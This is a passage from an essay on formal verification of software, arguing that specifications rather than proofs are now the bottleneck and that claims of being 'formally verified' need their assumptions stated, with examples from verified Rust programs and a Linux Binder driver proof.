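This is true of the proof but not of the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which every verified Rust program had a contract that referred to a separate specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of these programs still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or tools could explain some of the failures, but a specification that misses part of the requirement is the more likely cause. In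 one of their illustrations, the specification for the largest number in a list accepts any result that isn't negative, so a function could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still satisfy it.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore strengthens the case for full proof mainly where the specification is short or already exists, such as a published data format, an original program or the absence of crashes. For most application code, nobody has written down the intended behaviour precisely enough to prove, so light checks with good tests remain the better use of a reviewer's time.

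Whichever approach a project takes, its users need to know the conditions on its guarantee. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean many different things. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports its result in a better way, by stating what its proof about Binder, a Linux driver for communication between programs, doesn't cover. The theorem applies only to the code that decodes messages, assumes the sizes of data types, and concerns a rewritten version of the driver's code. A coding agent that reports a function as verified could attach a similar list of the harness's assumptions, stand-ins, loop bounds and enabled checks.
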